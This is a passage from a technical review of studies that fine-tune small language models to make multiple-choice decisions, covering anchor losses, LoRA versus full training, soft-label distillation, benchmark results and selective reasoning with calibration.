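Some good answers are longer than that, and 69 of the unmodified 4B model's replies were. It is therefore more useful to compare how many replies ended only before training with how many ended only after it. For the fully trained 4B model without anchors, these numbers were 19 and 21, so there was no sign of harm. The other 4B versions showed no sign of harm either.

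The 0.6B model did get worse:

| λ | Full: newly endless / newly ending | LoRA: newly endless / newly ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 / 1 | 7 / 1 |
| 0.1 | 13 / 2 | 11 / 2 |
| 0.01 | 12 / 2 | 19 / 2 |
| 0 | 20 / 2 | 38 / 2 |

Most of the new failures under full training were replies to requests for longer texts, often numbered lists that never finished. The imbalance is statistically significant for every λ below 1. At λ = 1 it falls just short of significance (p = 0.07), but with counts of seven against one, we can't conclude that the strongest anchor prevents all harm.

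The difference between the two sizes may come from how far training moved each model from the original. Without anchors, the KL divergence from the original at the start of the reply was 0.048 for the fully trained 4B model and 3.19 for the 0.6B model. Even with anchors at λ = 1, the 0.6B model's divergence was 0.062, higher than the 4B model's without them. The 0.6B model's results on Banking77 suggest that it also had much more to learn from the training data.

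Fine-tuning usually shortened the 4B model's replies to prompts that call for a short answer, whatever the value of λ. On 150 such prompts, the fully trained version with λ = 1 wrote a shorter reply than the original on 103 and a longer one on 35. Without anchors, the counts were 105 and 36. Shorter replies may be welcome there, but the anchors did not preserve the original style. The chat tests measured only length, endings and repetition, so they could miss a reply that ended properly but was less helpful than before.

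### Removing one anchor at a time

Li and Wagle repeated full training at λ = 1 with parts of the anchors missing:

| Anchors used | 4B: text after the answer | 0.6B: answers at the limit | 0.6B chat: newly endless / newly ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 | 7 / 1 |
| No surrounding text | 3 | 3 | 9 / 2 |
| No points off the correct path | 0 | 1 | 12 / 1 |
| Legal mass only | 16 | 39 | 14 / 2 |
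| None | 69 | 176 | 20 / 2 |

The legal-mass anchor prevents many of the runaway answers by itself, even though it does not apply after the bracket. The invalid-token anchor removes most of the rest, and the anchor on the surrounding text removes the last few. Presumably the anchors inside the tree also limit changes elsewhere because the weights are shared.

Divergence after the bracket is a better indicator of runaway answers than divergence at the start of the reply. With legal mass only, the 4B model diverged more at the start of the reply than with no anchors (0.104 against 0.048), but it diverged less after the bracket (0.136 against 0.305) and had far fewer runaway answers. This makes sense because the program had already supplied the start of the reply in this test.

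Li and Wagle conclude that every anchor site has its own role. Their experiment supports this only in part, since they never removed the legal-mass anchor or the invalid-token anchor on its own. The evidence is weakest for the points off the correct path. Leaving them out caused no extra runaway answers, and the rise from 7 to 12 endless chats is small for single training runs. But without them, the 0.6B model's ECE on JevBench was 0.165 instead of 0.118, and the 4B model scored 1.8 points lower on Banking77. A team that finds training too slow could try dropping these points first, then check the model's calibration.

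### LoRA or full training

Li and Wagle's best 4B result without reasoning came from LoRA with λ = 1. That model got 84.0% of the JevBench items right, with an ECE of 0.050, compared with 81.4% and 0.057 for the unmodified model. It was right on 13 items that the unmodified model got wrong, and wrong on 7 that the unmodified model got right. Chance could easily produce that split (p = 0.26), so it is weak evidence for the improvement in accuracy that Li and Wagle report.

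It is also the best of eight trained versions of the 4B model, all tested on the same 231 items, so some of its lead is probably due to luck. The four LoRA versions average 82.1%, less than one percentage point above the unmodified model.

The evidence for LoRA's advantage over full training is stronger. At λ = 1, LoRA did better on ten items and worse on one (p = 0.01). It was also ahead at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0, though not significantly, and about level at λ = 0.01. This advantage was specific to JevBench. At λ = 1, both methods averaged 78.9% on the six general benchmarks, and they scored 75.4% and 75.2% on Banking77.

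A sign test accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in training, and Li and Wagle trained each version only once. In *Our Own Jev*, a report from PayPal's AI group, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained a two-billion-parameter model on a later release of the same data, and its accuracy on JevBench's 111 hard items rose from 61.3% to 73.0%. The two runs differed in more than the random seed, so chance in training may not explain the whole increase. On the same items, Li and Wagle's LoRA model led the unmodified one by only four questions, 76 to 72.

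LoRA might do better on the 4B model because it changes the model less. With λ = 1, its divergence after the bracket was about half that of full training. But LoRA doesn't protect the model's other behaviour by itself. Without anchors, the 4B LoRA model diverged more at the start of the reply than the fully trained one (0.222 against 0.048), and the 0.6B LoRA model had the most endless chats of any version.

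On the small model, LoRA also learns the trained tasks less well. With λ = 1, it reached 54.9% on Banking77, compared with 60.5% for full training. *UltraBERT-JEV* (Mohapatra, 2026) reports a similar pattern with the same loss and anchors, also at λ = 1, on 13,000 examples. Qwen3-0.6B correctly answered 67.6% of held-out questions from the training datasets after full training and 63.0% after LoRA. On six benchmarks outside the training data, LoRA was slightly ahead, at 56.9% against 56.1%. Full training therefore seems better for a small model that needs to improve at one kind of decision, while the 4B model does at least as well with LoRA.

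### When the protection matters

Anchors are most useful when the same weights must both make decisions and write text for people. This arrangement is becoming easier to run. According to *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026), vLLM, a widely used serving program, now returns structured decisions from compatible generative models. The paper tests this feature with a LoRA version of Qwen3-0.6B that flags toxic comments. If a help desk also used such a model to answer customers, endless replies would be a problem.

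CLSGen, proposed by Yoon and colleagues, protects text generation by training the model to classify and to write an explanation at the same time, adding the two losses. This suits a company that wants explanations. However, every training example needs a written explanation, which another language model has to supply, whereas anchors need only the original model's predictions.

A copy that only makes decisions needs much less protection, because it never writes anything and so it doesn't matter what it would have written after the bracket. Geuter and colleagues train their decision models with LoRA, without anchors or other additional losses. In three of their four models, they let each token attend to later ones, which rules out ordinary text generation. When they need written reasoning, they use the base model without the LoRA matrices.

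A help desk can do the same if it keeps the LoRA matrices separate instead of merging them into the original weights as Li and Wagle do. Its program can then switch the matrices on to sort a message and off to draft the reply, so the reply comes from exactly the original model. The drawback is that the model has to read the message twice, because results stored with the matrices on aren't valid with them off. The 0.6B model, whose conversation was damaged most, is small enough that the help desk could also keep two complete copies.

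## Training on 261,561 decisions: a case for fine-tuning

A team can train a copy of a model much more aggressively if that copy only makes decisions and doesn't also have to write. Geuter and colleagues trained four models this way on 261,561 decisions, and all four did clearly better on OpenDecisions. One of them was Qwen3.5-4B, which Li and Wagle had barely improved outside intent classification.

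### Where the questions come from

| Source of the questions | Number | What the model learns to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| 79 public tasks and some custom questions, collected by the open project decider | 163,732 | Average of the dataset's label and a teacher's answer |
| Four public datasets on which several people voted | 9,168 | Average of the votes and the teacher's answer |
| Questions written by language models | 60,219 | The teacher's answer |
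| Questions written by code | 28,442 | The exact answer or probabilities |

The teacher is Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model that reasons before it answers. It answers each question twice, and the average of the two answers is a soft label, which assigns a probability to each option instead of marking one as right.

Suppose a dataset lists billing as the right team for a message, while the teacher gives billing 0.70 and account access 0.30. The target is the average, 0.85 and 0.15. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the target probabilities $t_k$ and the model's probabilities $p_k$:

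$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k$$

The loss is 0.49 if the model answers 0.95 and 0.05, and reaches its minimum of 0.42 if the model answers 0.85 and 0.15. With an ordinary label, the loss would keep falling as the probability of billing approached 1.

Most of the model-written questions also come from Qwen3.8-27B. It wrote each one with an intended answer, without reasoning. Geuter and colleagues then had the model solve each question with reasoning, and kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

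### The training procedure

The letter readout takes the model's last internal state, a long list of numbers h, and multiplies it by one row of output weights for each letter. Geuter and colleagues copied these rows, $W_0$, into a small new output layer and added a correction:

$$z = W_0 h + A\,\mathrm{std}(h) + b$$

Here z holds the options' scores, and std(h) is h after rescaling to a standard range. The trainable parts A and b start at zero, so before training the model gives exactly the same answers as the unmodified readout.

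The correction and the LoRA matrices throughout the network train together. Each step covers 65,536 tokens, including padding, and three of the models train for 1,500 steps, or about 98 million tokens. Qwen3.5-4B did no better after 1,500 steps than after 800, so its released version stops at 800. The program shuffles the options during training, which reduces the influence of their order but doesn't remove it. In an earlier setup, the trained 4B model still changed about 6% of its choice and yes/no answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

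Geuter and colleagues train every model three times with different random seeds, then average the three sets of weights. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the three. They then fit a temperature for each question type on kinds of task that are not in the training data. They released the four models as Jeff 1.1, so a help desk can use one without collecting any training data.

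### Gains on OpenDecisions

| Model | Intelligence | Calibration | Capability | Gain in Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.1 → 68.4 | 81.2 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 79.3 | 15.7 ± 2.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 64.0 → 77.2 | 86.8 → 92.8 | 75.4 → 85.0 | 9.6 ± 2.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5 → 81.2 | 90.5 → 92.5 | 79.0 → 86.8 | 7.8 ± 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.9 → 83.5 | 87.4 → 94.5 | 79.6 → 89.0 | 9.4 ± 2.0 |

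The margins are 95% intervals, so chance in the choice of questions or in training is unlikely to explain any of these gains. After training, the 4B model scores about the same as the unmodified 31B model and Jev, which scored 80.1. The trained 31B model scores 8.9 points higher than Jev.

But some of the gain may be specific to this test. Geuter and colleagues wrote OpenDecisions themselves and used it to choose settings such as the number of training steps. For Gemma 4 31B, the score peaked at step 1,500, and they released that version. Choosing the number of steps this way probably adds little to the reported gain, because stopping at 800 steps would have lowered the scores of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 12B by less than two points.

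A more specific concern is that the same code generated 28,442 of the training questions and, with different random numbers, 599 of the 2,352 test questions. When the researchers trained Gemma 4 31B without those 28,442 questions, its Capability was 1.8 points lower, so most of the 9.4-point gain remained.

The teacher's role is harder to assess. Qwen3.8-27B was also one of the three models that checked the labels of the other 1,753 test questions, so a model that learns to imitate it may also learn to share its mistakes. Results from an earlier version of the recipe, Jeff 1.0, offer a partial check. That version used different teachers and no questions from the test's code. These are Gemma 4 31B's Capability scores before and after that training, by the origin of the test questions:

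| Origin of the test questions | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written and labelled by code | 599 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Written by Claude models | 1,443 | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| Real user requests | 310 | 78.6 | 77.0 |

The gain on the code-written questions is good evidence of real improvement, because neither a teacher's opinions nor familiarity with the code can explain it. The lack of a gain on real requests is less encouraging, since those are closest to what a help desk receives, but there are only 310 of them, and the current recipe may do better.

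### Other decisions

Seven public datasets that the researchers kept out of training give a more independent test:

| Model | All seven datasets | Without CommitmentBank | Largest dataset | TypeSafe's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.8% → 85.0% | 77.4% → 85.5% | 74.1% → 79.6% | 80.7% → 75.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 87.8% → 86.3% | 87.0% → 87.6% | 78.9% → 79.5% | 84.9% → 80.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.3% → 89.4% | 89.1% → 89.8% | 81.4% → 82.6% | 84.3% → 84.6% |
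| Gemma 4 31B | 88.4% → 88.2% | 88.9% → 89.9% | 81.9% → 82.3% | 87.5% → 87.0% |

Training clearly improves the 4B model on new datasets but hardly changes the average for the three larger models. The small drops for the Gemma models come from the 56 questions of CommitmentBank, where the 31B model went from 48 right answers to 44. Without this dataset, all three larger models gain, but by about one point or less.

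The contrast with OpenDecisions may arise partly because several of these datasets are easy for large models. Qwen3.6-27B was already right on every question in one of them. But the larger models gained only 0.4 to 1.2 points on the largest dataset, which leaves more room for improvement.

After fine-tuning, the 4B model got about 20 fewer of TypeSafe's 348 published example decisions right. The reference answers come from language models, so some of these changes may not be errors. Input length may be another reason for the drop. More than a third of the examples exceed 8,192 tokens, the longest input used in training, and Li and Wagle also saw signs that training on short texts harms decisions about long ones. A company with long documents should test for this before it replaces an unmodified model with a fine-tuned one.

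On the public JevBench items, the 4B model improved from 80.1% to 85.7%, or from 185 right answers to 198. The larger models each gained only three to six right answers. On JevBench's official leaderboard in November 2026, the trained 4B model scored 77.3 for Capability and Jev scored 77.1. The submitted version also reasons on a small share of questions, which added about two points on OpenDecisions, so in a single pass it would probably be slightly behind Jev. Even so, the leaderboard result supports the near tie, using questions that Geuter and colleagues didn't write.

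### Knowledge tests

Training also raised scores on the six benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.3% → 82.6% | 0.079 → 0.039 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79.9% → 84.8% | 0.167 → 0.041 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 86.5% → 89.6% | 0.054 → 0.033 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.2% → 89.5% | 0.110 → 0.035 |

The training data includes other questions from four of these benchmarks: BoolQ, ARC, MMLU and WinoGrande. Gains on those four therefore show improvement on familiar tasks, but are weak evidence of improvement on new ones. MMLU-Pro is more informative because it was not a training source. The 4B model's accuracy on it rose from 41.3% to 56.6%, although training on the related MMLU probably helped.

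Training made both Gemma models much better calibrated. The 31B model's calibration error fell by two thirds, to about the same as Jev's 0.032. The model also became less dependent on temperature scaling, as its fitted temperature for choices fell from about 6 to 1.5. A mismatch between the questions used to fit the temperature and those a company receives therefore does less harm.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

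Geuter and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time to see which parts produce the gain. They did this with Gemma 4 31B and the Jeff 1.0 version, which used 417,825 questions and 400 steps:

| Variant | Capability |
|---|---|
| No training | 79.6 |
| Full recipe, mean of three runs | 84.4 |
| Output layer only | 78.9 |
| LoRA only, with the original letter rows | 84.9 |
| Output layer trained first, then both together | 82.5 |
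| Full recipe without the teacher-labelled questions | 82.5 |
| Full recipe with single right answers instead of soft labels | 84.1 |
| Full recipe on the base model | 70.3 |

Training only the output layer gave no improvement, while LoRA gave the full improvement without a new output layer. The same was true of Qwen3.5-4B on the seven public datasets, where a new output layer alone raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5%, which is within the margin of error, compared with 85.0% for the LoRA recipe. The unmodified model's last internal state apparently doesn't contain the better answers in a form that a simple layer can extract, so the network has to process the question differently, which LoRA can train it to do.

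The existing letter rows are good enough, so anyone copying the recipe does not need a special output layer. The rank of the LoRA matrices hardly mattered either, with scores between 84.4 and 84.9 at ranks 16, 32, 64 and 128.

After the same training, the base model reached only 70.3, which is 9.3 points below what the instruction-tuned model scored with no decision training. A few hundred steps of decision training evidently can't replace instruction tuning.

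The evidence on labels is weaker. Removing about 50,000 teacher-labelled questions lowered the score by 1.9 points, but the margin of error was 2.2, so the drop could be due to chance. Replacing the soft labels with single right answers made no measurable difference. The soft target of 0.85 and 0.15 in the earlier example looks sensible, but using "billing" alone as the label might have worked as well.

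### Why the two studies disagree about the 4B model

Li and Wagle conclude that fine-tuning brings diminishing returns for Qwen3.5-4B, while Geuter and colleagues report that this model gained the most. Both groups used LoRA with the same learning rate, and the fairest comparison is with Li and Wagle's best LoRA version:

| | Li and Wagle | Geuter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 12,000 | 261,561 |
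| Labels | From the datasets | Mostly from a teacher, or averaged with its answers |
| Trained on other questions from the six general benchmarks | No | Yes, from four of them |
| Accuracy on public JevBench | 81.4% → 84.0% | 80.1% → 85.7% |
| Average on six general benchmarks | 78.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 82.6% |
| Capability on OpenDecisions | Not tested | 63.6 → 79.3 |

On the public JevBench items, the two trained models differ by only four questions, 194 against 198. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the other tests and from how the studies report their results.

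The choice of metric noticeably affects the size of the gain. On those 231 items, Geuter and colleagues' 4B model gained 5.6 points in accuracy but 9.3 in Capability. OpenDecisions also has more room for improvement than the public JevBench items. But scoring doesn't explain all of the gain on OpenDecisions, since the 22-point increase in Intelligence would correspond to about 17 points of accuracy on four-option questions.

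The studies do disagree on the six general benchmarks. Training on related questions must explain part of this, and the different starting points explain another part. Geuter and colleagues' letter readout scored 69.8% on MMLU before training and 78.1% after. Li and Wagle's numbered readout scored 77.1% without any training, on a sample that seems about two points easier. A better prompt might therefore provide most of the MMLU gain. The starting point can't explain the gaps on MMLU-Pro and WinoGrande, where the trained model scored 56.6% and 77.8%, compared with 47.1% and 66.2% for Li and Wagle's unmodified model.

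Together, the two studies show that suitable training can make this 4B model substantially better at many decisions, but that training on a few public datasets often doesn't. Why one set of questions works so much better than another is still conjecture.

The number of questions is probably not the main reason for the gain. The Jeff 1.0 recipe used 417,825 questions and raised the 4B model only from 63.6 to 66.7, and the researchers found no benefit from training longer on them. The later recipe added 12.6 points with a smaller set. It also changed the teacher, introduced the code-written questions, trained for longer, averaged three runs and let tokens attend to later ones. Geuter and colleagues suspect that the new data produced most of the gain, but they never tested these changes separately on the 4B model.

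Labels or questions from a stronger model are a plausible cause. Li and Wagle deliberately used none, and their list of official JevBench results includes several other systems built on Qwen3.5-4B:

| System | Training | Accuracy on 308 secret questions |
|---|---|---|
| open-alternative-jev | None | 24.4% |
| SemIf | None | 26.3% |
| JevK5 | 3,272 teacher questions and as many public ones | 33.1% |
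| Hopper | Synthetic and public questions | 34.1% |
| Imajev | Human labels, model-made labels and teacher questions | 37.0% |
| Plumb | JevK5, trained further on teacher questions, past errors and long documents | 38.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, but all four systems trained with synthetic or teacher questions scored higher than both unmodified ones. JevK5 used only about 6,500 questions. Fine-tuning alone isn't enough, since reflex was fine-tuned and scored 28.2%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the projects differ in many other ways and their developers could improve their systems between submissions.

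Another plausible cause is that the larger collection covers more kinds of decision. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *StartLux-Decision* by adding data on ratings, safety, preferences and logic to the training of a 4B model. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on 18 test tasks of those kinds and by 0.3 points on the others. Similarly, Li and Wagle found that training on intents improved performance on bank queries but not much else. If coverage is the main cause, a company gains from fine-tuning when the training questions include its kind of decision, regardless of how many other questions there are.

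A direct test would be to train two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 261,561 questions, one with the teacher's labels and one without, and compare them on the public JevBench items and the six general benchmarks.

### The case for reinforcement learning

Geuter and colleagues used ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the known answer to each question. TypeSafe uses RLCD, its form of reinforcement learning. Almeida points out that a model that is right 95% of the time still can't automate a task if there is no way to tell which 5% of its answers are wrong.

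That is a good reason to train a model on its probabilities, but supervised training can do this too. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each option is right. With a fixed list of options and a known answer, a program can also calculate the exact average reward over all the model's possible choices, so there is no need to estimate it by trial and error with reinforcement learning.

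Geuter and colleagues tried a reward of this kind as their closest equivalent to RLCD. They gave Qwen3.5-4B's output layer an extra option, "abstain". A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses r points and abstaining earns nothing. With $\pi$ for the probabilities and y for the right option, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EU}} = -\Big(\pi_y - r\sum_{j \neq y} \pi_j\Big)$$

The best strategy is to answer only when the top option has a probability of at least r/(1 + r), which is 0.75 when r = 3. The researchers averaged this loss with cross-entropy and ignored the abstain option when testing.

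With r = 3, accuracy on the seven public datasets was 79.4%, compared with 78.5% for cross-entropy alone. The margin of error is as large as that difference. Before temperature scaling, the ECE was lower than with cross-entropy alone (0.076 against 0.092), but after scaling it was no better. With LoRA on Gemma 4 31B, results were about the same with and without the reward. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed its method, so the actual method may work better than this imitation.

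In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) trained small Qwen models on 13.05 million decisions, mostly with an added reinforcement learning term. For each question, this method adds random noise to the options' scores four times, rates the resulting probabilities, and moves the model's scores towards the versions that rated above average. Their decision-only 4B model, trained with this term, got 86.0% right on a large Chinese benchmark. They didn't train a 4B or 2B version without the term, so the study doesn't show that it helps.

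The strongest competitor to Geuter and colleagues' 31B model on OpenDecisions is StartLux-27B Instant, with a Capability of 88.5 against 89.0. The difference is well inside its margin of 1.6 points. StartLux was slightly more accurate, and the 31B model was slightly better calibrated. Both of these leading one-pass systems in the comparison were trained with supervised learning. Zhuang and colleagues also have their own version of RLCD, which uses reinforcement learning, but they apply it only to a second family of StartLux models, which can reason in text before answering. The Instant models learn by supervised training alone.

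StartLux differs mostly in the scale of its training. For the 27B model, Zhuang and colleagues first trained all the weights on about 0.8 million examples, then trained added matrices on about 1.7 million more and averaged four runs. The two 4B models allow a cleaner comparison because both start from Qwen3.5-4B. StartLux scored 82.2 after training on about 4.4 million examples, while the simple recipe scored 79.3 with about a seventeenth as many.

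### The case for a special architecture

The Instant models do change the architecture, by using bidirectional attention. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the model processes the customer's message before it has seen the list of teams. Bidirectional attention lets the tokens of the message draw on the options too. In controlled comparisons with the same data, Zhuang and colleagues found that it raised scores at four of five model sizes, by up to 2.4 points. Repeated runs with identical settings differed by 0.2 to 0.7 points, so the largest gains are probably real. Geuter and colleagues found no benefit for Gemma 4 31B, where the score changed by −0.2 ± 1.1, and released that model without bidirectional attention.

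Almeida's "parallel sampler" addresses the separate problem of answering several questions about one text. The Jeff models run once for every question, so a program that asks twenty questions about a contract processes the contract twenty times. Producing all the answers at once could save most of that work. An ordinary model can also save much of it by storing and reusing its results for the contract. Bidirectional attention rules this out because it makes those results depend on the question that follows.

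Jev still leads the trained 31B model on the six knowledge benchmarks, where it averages 92.9% compared with 89.5%, and on the 35 OpenDecisions questions with known answer probabilities. These leads could come from RLCD, the architecture, or a larger underlying model that knows more. TypeSafe could help settle the question by publishing a comparison of the same model trained with and without RLCD.

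## Reasoning before the probabilities are read

The unmodified Qwen3.5-4B makes most of its JevBench mistakes on the hard items, where a single pass gives it no room to write down intermediate results. The model also has a reasoning mode, in which it writes out its working before it answers. A program can read the option probabilities after this reasoning, so a team that needs better answers to hard questions may not have to fine-tune.

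Li and Wagle call this combination "Thinking Jev". Their program switches on the reasoning mode and adds a sentence to the prompt that states the token limit. If the model is still reasoning at the limit, the program cuts it off. It then closes the reasoning block, adds "Best answer: [", and scores the numbered options as before. The limit caps the computation used for reasoning, and the program gets its probabilities even if the reasoning stops mid-sentence.

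### Accuracy at different limits

These are the results on the 231 public JevBench items. The costs at the end of each row follow Li and Wagle's pricing method:

| Token limit | Accuracy | Hard items | ECE | Brier score | Tokens written, average | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 81.4% | 64.9% | 0.057 | 0.247 | 0 | $30 |
| 256 | 80.5% | 60.4% | 0.075 | 0.247 | 255 | $90 |
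| 512 | 84.8% | 68.5% | 0.072 | 0.198 | 462 | $137 |
| 1,024 | 89.2% | 78.4% | 0.042 | 0.158 | 711 | $194 |
| 2,048 | 91.8% | 83.8% | 0.066 | 0.136 | 1,115 | $287 |
| 4,096 | 94.8% | 90.1% | 0.042 | 0.078 | 1,822 | $450 |

Reasoning for up to 256 tokens doesn't improve accuracy, because the model starts by restating the task. The improvement at 512 tokens could be chance (p = 0.17). At 1,024 tokens, reasoning corrected 24 wrong answers and made 6 correct ones wrong (p = 0.001). At 4,096 tokens, it corrected 35 and made 4 wrong. Two other wordings of the instruction gave 89.2% and 89.6% accuracy at 1,024 tokens, so the result doesn't depend on one particular wording.

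With the highest limit, the small model got 219 items right, one more than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Li and Wagle ran GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning, so this result is weak evidence of how the two compare at their best.

Of the 12 remaining errors, 11 came from reasoning that hit the limit, and 6 of those were on questions about dates and quantities. The model got 5 of the 15 date and quantity questions right without reasoning and 9 with it. A higher limit might fix a few more errors.

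In the same figures, unfinished reasoning is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. The model got one item wrong out of the 172 on which it finished its reasoning, and 11 wrong out of the other 59. A program can always detect whether the reasoning finished, so a help desk could send the unfinished cases to a person.

Li and Wagle tested reasoning only on JevBench, but Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, found a similar gain with the same model on 768 questions from three other datasets. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 85.6% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. But Duan and colleagues found that reasoning gave general language models almost no gain on questions about long documents.

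### What the reasoning costs

At the highest limit, a million decisions cost about $450, which is 15 times the price without reasoning. The average decision has 673 input tokens at $0.046 per million and 1,822 reasoning tokens at $0.23 per million:

$$673 \times 0.046 + 1822 \times 0.23 \approx 31 + 419 = 450$$

Li and Wagle price reasoning tokens at five times the input rate because the model has to produce them one at a time. The amount of arithmetic grows only 4.4-fold. The total is $327 or $366 under two other pricing assumptions, and under all three it is far below the $2,477 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

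The delay from reasoning may matter more than the cost. In Li and Wagle's unoptimised program, the typical decision took 0.2 seconds without reasoning and almost 20 seconds with reasoning limited to 1,024 tokens. Geuter and colleagues measured 4 milliseconds per token with fast serving software. At that speed, the average reasoning would take about 3 seconds with the same limit and 7 seconds with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A delay of several seconds is fine for sorting e-mail but awkward for a customer waiting in a chat window.

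### Reasoning only on uncertain cases

Most messages don't need reasoning. Suppose the help desk lets the 4B model reason, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, only on the 20% of messages where its first answer has the lowest confidence. The first pass costs $30 per million messages. Reasoning adds about $39 if it is as long as on JevBench, or $53 if it always reaches the limit. The total is $69 to $83, compared with $194 for reasoning about every message.

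Geuter and colleagues offer this option with their trained models. If the calibrated confidence of the first answer falls below a threshold, the original model, without the LoRA matrices, writes up to 512 tokens of reasoning. The trained model then reads the question again with the reasoning attached. The program averages the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities and applies a separate temperature. For the trained Gemma 4 31B, the results on OpenDecisions were:

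| Questions that reason | Intelligence | Calibration | Capability | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 94.5 | 89.0 | 0 |
| 16.5% | 89.4 | 95.7 | 92.5 | 41 |
| About half | 93.3 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 108 |

Reasoning on the least certain sixth of the questions added 3.5 points, and extending it to another third of them added only 1.6 more. The model's confidence is evidently a good guide to where reasoning helps. In a similar run, the median response still took about 50 milliseconds, but one decision in ten took more than 2.5 seconds.

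The trained 4B model gained less, from 79.3 to 81.0, when it reasoned on 20% of questions. This may be because its reasoning is limited to 256 tokens, a length at which Li and Wagle saw no benefit for the unmodified version.

Selective reasoning can only correct mistakes the model is unsure about. If the model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.99, reasoning is never triggered. Without temperature scaling, the unmodified Gemma 4 31B is so overconfident that a threshold of 0.80 would seldom trigger reasoning. Scaling can't help if the model is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong, because no threshold would then separate the errors from the correct answers.

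Low confidence can also be correct, as with the draw from the bag of six red balls and four blue ones. Reasoning can't reveal which ball will come out, and it could make the probabilities less accurate. If the model concludes that red is more likely, the readout could then give red a probability near 1 instead of 0.6. The message about the double charge and the failed login poses the same risk. If the model settles on billing while reasoning, the probability of billing could pass the threshold and the login problem could go unnoticed. Geuter and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed confidence threshold is a crude rule for questions whose true answer is a spread of probabilities.

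### When to start and when to stop

Zheng and Chen use a better criterion for starting, which is whether reasoning is likely to improve the answer:

$$\text{benefit} = P(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - P(\text{right} \to \text{wrong})$$

If reasoning has a 30% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 5% chance of spoiling a right one, the benefit is the difference, 0.25. A question that is uncertain by nature should score close to zero, because reasoning changes nothing. Two small statistical models estimate these chances from the first answer, the length of the question and the language model's internal state. Zheng and Chen set the threshold so that the language model would reason about roughly three quarters of the questions, a high share that suits their difficult test sets.

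Stopping takes two more steps. After every fourth sentence of reasoning, another small model estimates whether the options are worth checking yet. If they are, the program reads the option probabilities while the reasoning continues in the background. It accepts the answer and cancels the rest if the probabilities are concentrated enough:

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log K} \geq 0.70$$

H is the entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and log K when all K options are equally likely. With two options, the rule requires a probability of about 0.95 for the preferred one. With four, about 0.91 is enough if the others share the rest equally. A team that needs a guaranteed accuracy still has to test the accepted answers, because the 0.70 is not a probability of being right.

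| Method, all with Qwen3.5-4B | Accuracy | Time per question | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 71.0% | 0.08 s | 1 |
| Always reason, limit 512 | 77.1% | 4.8 s | 513 |
| Selective, limit 1,024 | 84.4% | 5.1 s | 525 |
| Always reason, limit 1,024 | 85.6% | 9.4 s | 1,023 |
| Always reason, limit 2,048 | 87.1% | 17.4 s | 1,888 |
| Reason and write the answer, limit 8,192 | 74.7% | 38.2 s | 4,142 |

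The selective method is almost as accurate as always reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens, and takes just over half the time. In a comparison using identical reasoning, stopping early saved 34% of the time and lost two correct answers out of 768.

The last row shows that letting the model finish and write its own answer was much slower and less accurate than cutting it off at 1,024 tokens and reading the options' probabilities. Reading the probabilities always produces an answer, but many written replies probably ran out of tokens before giving one, and Zheng and Chen count invalid answers as errors.

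This method needs labelled data. The language model's weights stay fixed, but Zheng and Chen trained a small output layer and the control models on about a thousand questions from two of the three datasets. On the third, ARC-Challenge, the selective method raised accuracy from 88.3% to 93.8%, while always reasoning up to 1,024 tokens reached 96.1%. So the rules for starting and stopping reasoning work on a new kind of question, but less well.

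*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) tested whether reasoning for too long turns right answers into wrong ones on mathematics problems. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters already had the right answer, further reasoning lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, mostly on a few problems. But across six reasoning models, the chains that were still running kept or improved their answers. Accuracy fell at longer lengths because of which chains were still running. On this evidence, stopping early mainly saves time.

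### Confidence after reasoning

Once a model has reasoned, the probability of its answer token may be a poor measure of confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that this token only copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability shows how clearly the reasoning points to an option but is weak evidence that the reasoning is right.

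The researchers ran two experiments on released Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the first, each model answered every question 64 times, reasoning before each answer. Depending on the model and dataset, 94.6% to 99.9% of the answers had a probability above 0.99, whether they were right or wrong. In the second, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that ended in the opposite answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with near certainty. The help desk equivalent would be pasting the reasoning about another customer's forgotten password into the double-charge request and getting "account access" with a probability of 0.99.

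Yaldiz and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy improved, but the models remained overconfident. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the better of the answers it already produces, and almost none of these models' answers expressed any doubt. The models were overconfident before this training, so a team can't avoid the problem just by skipping reinforcement learning.

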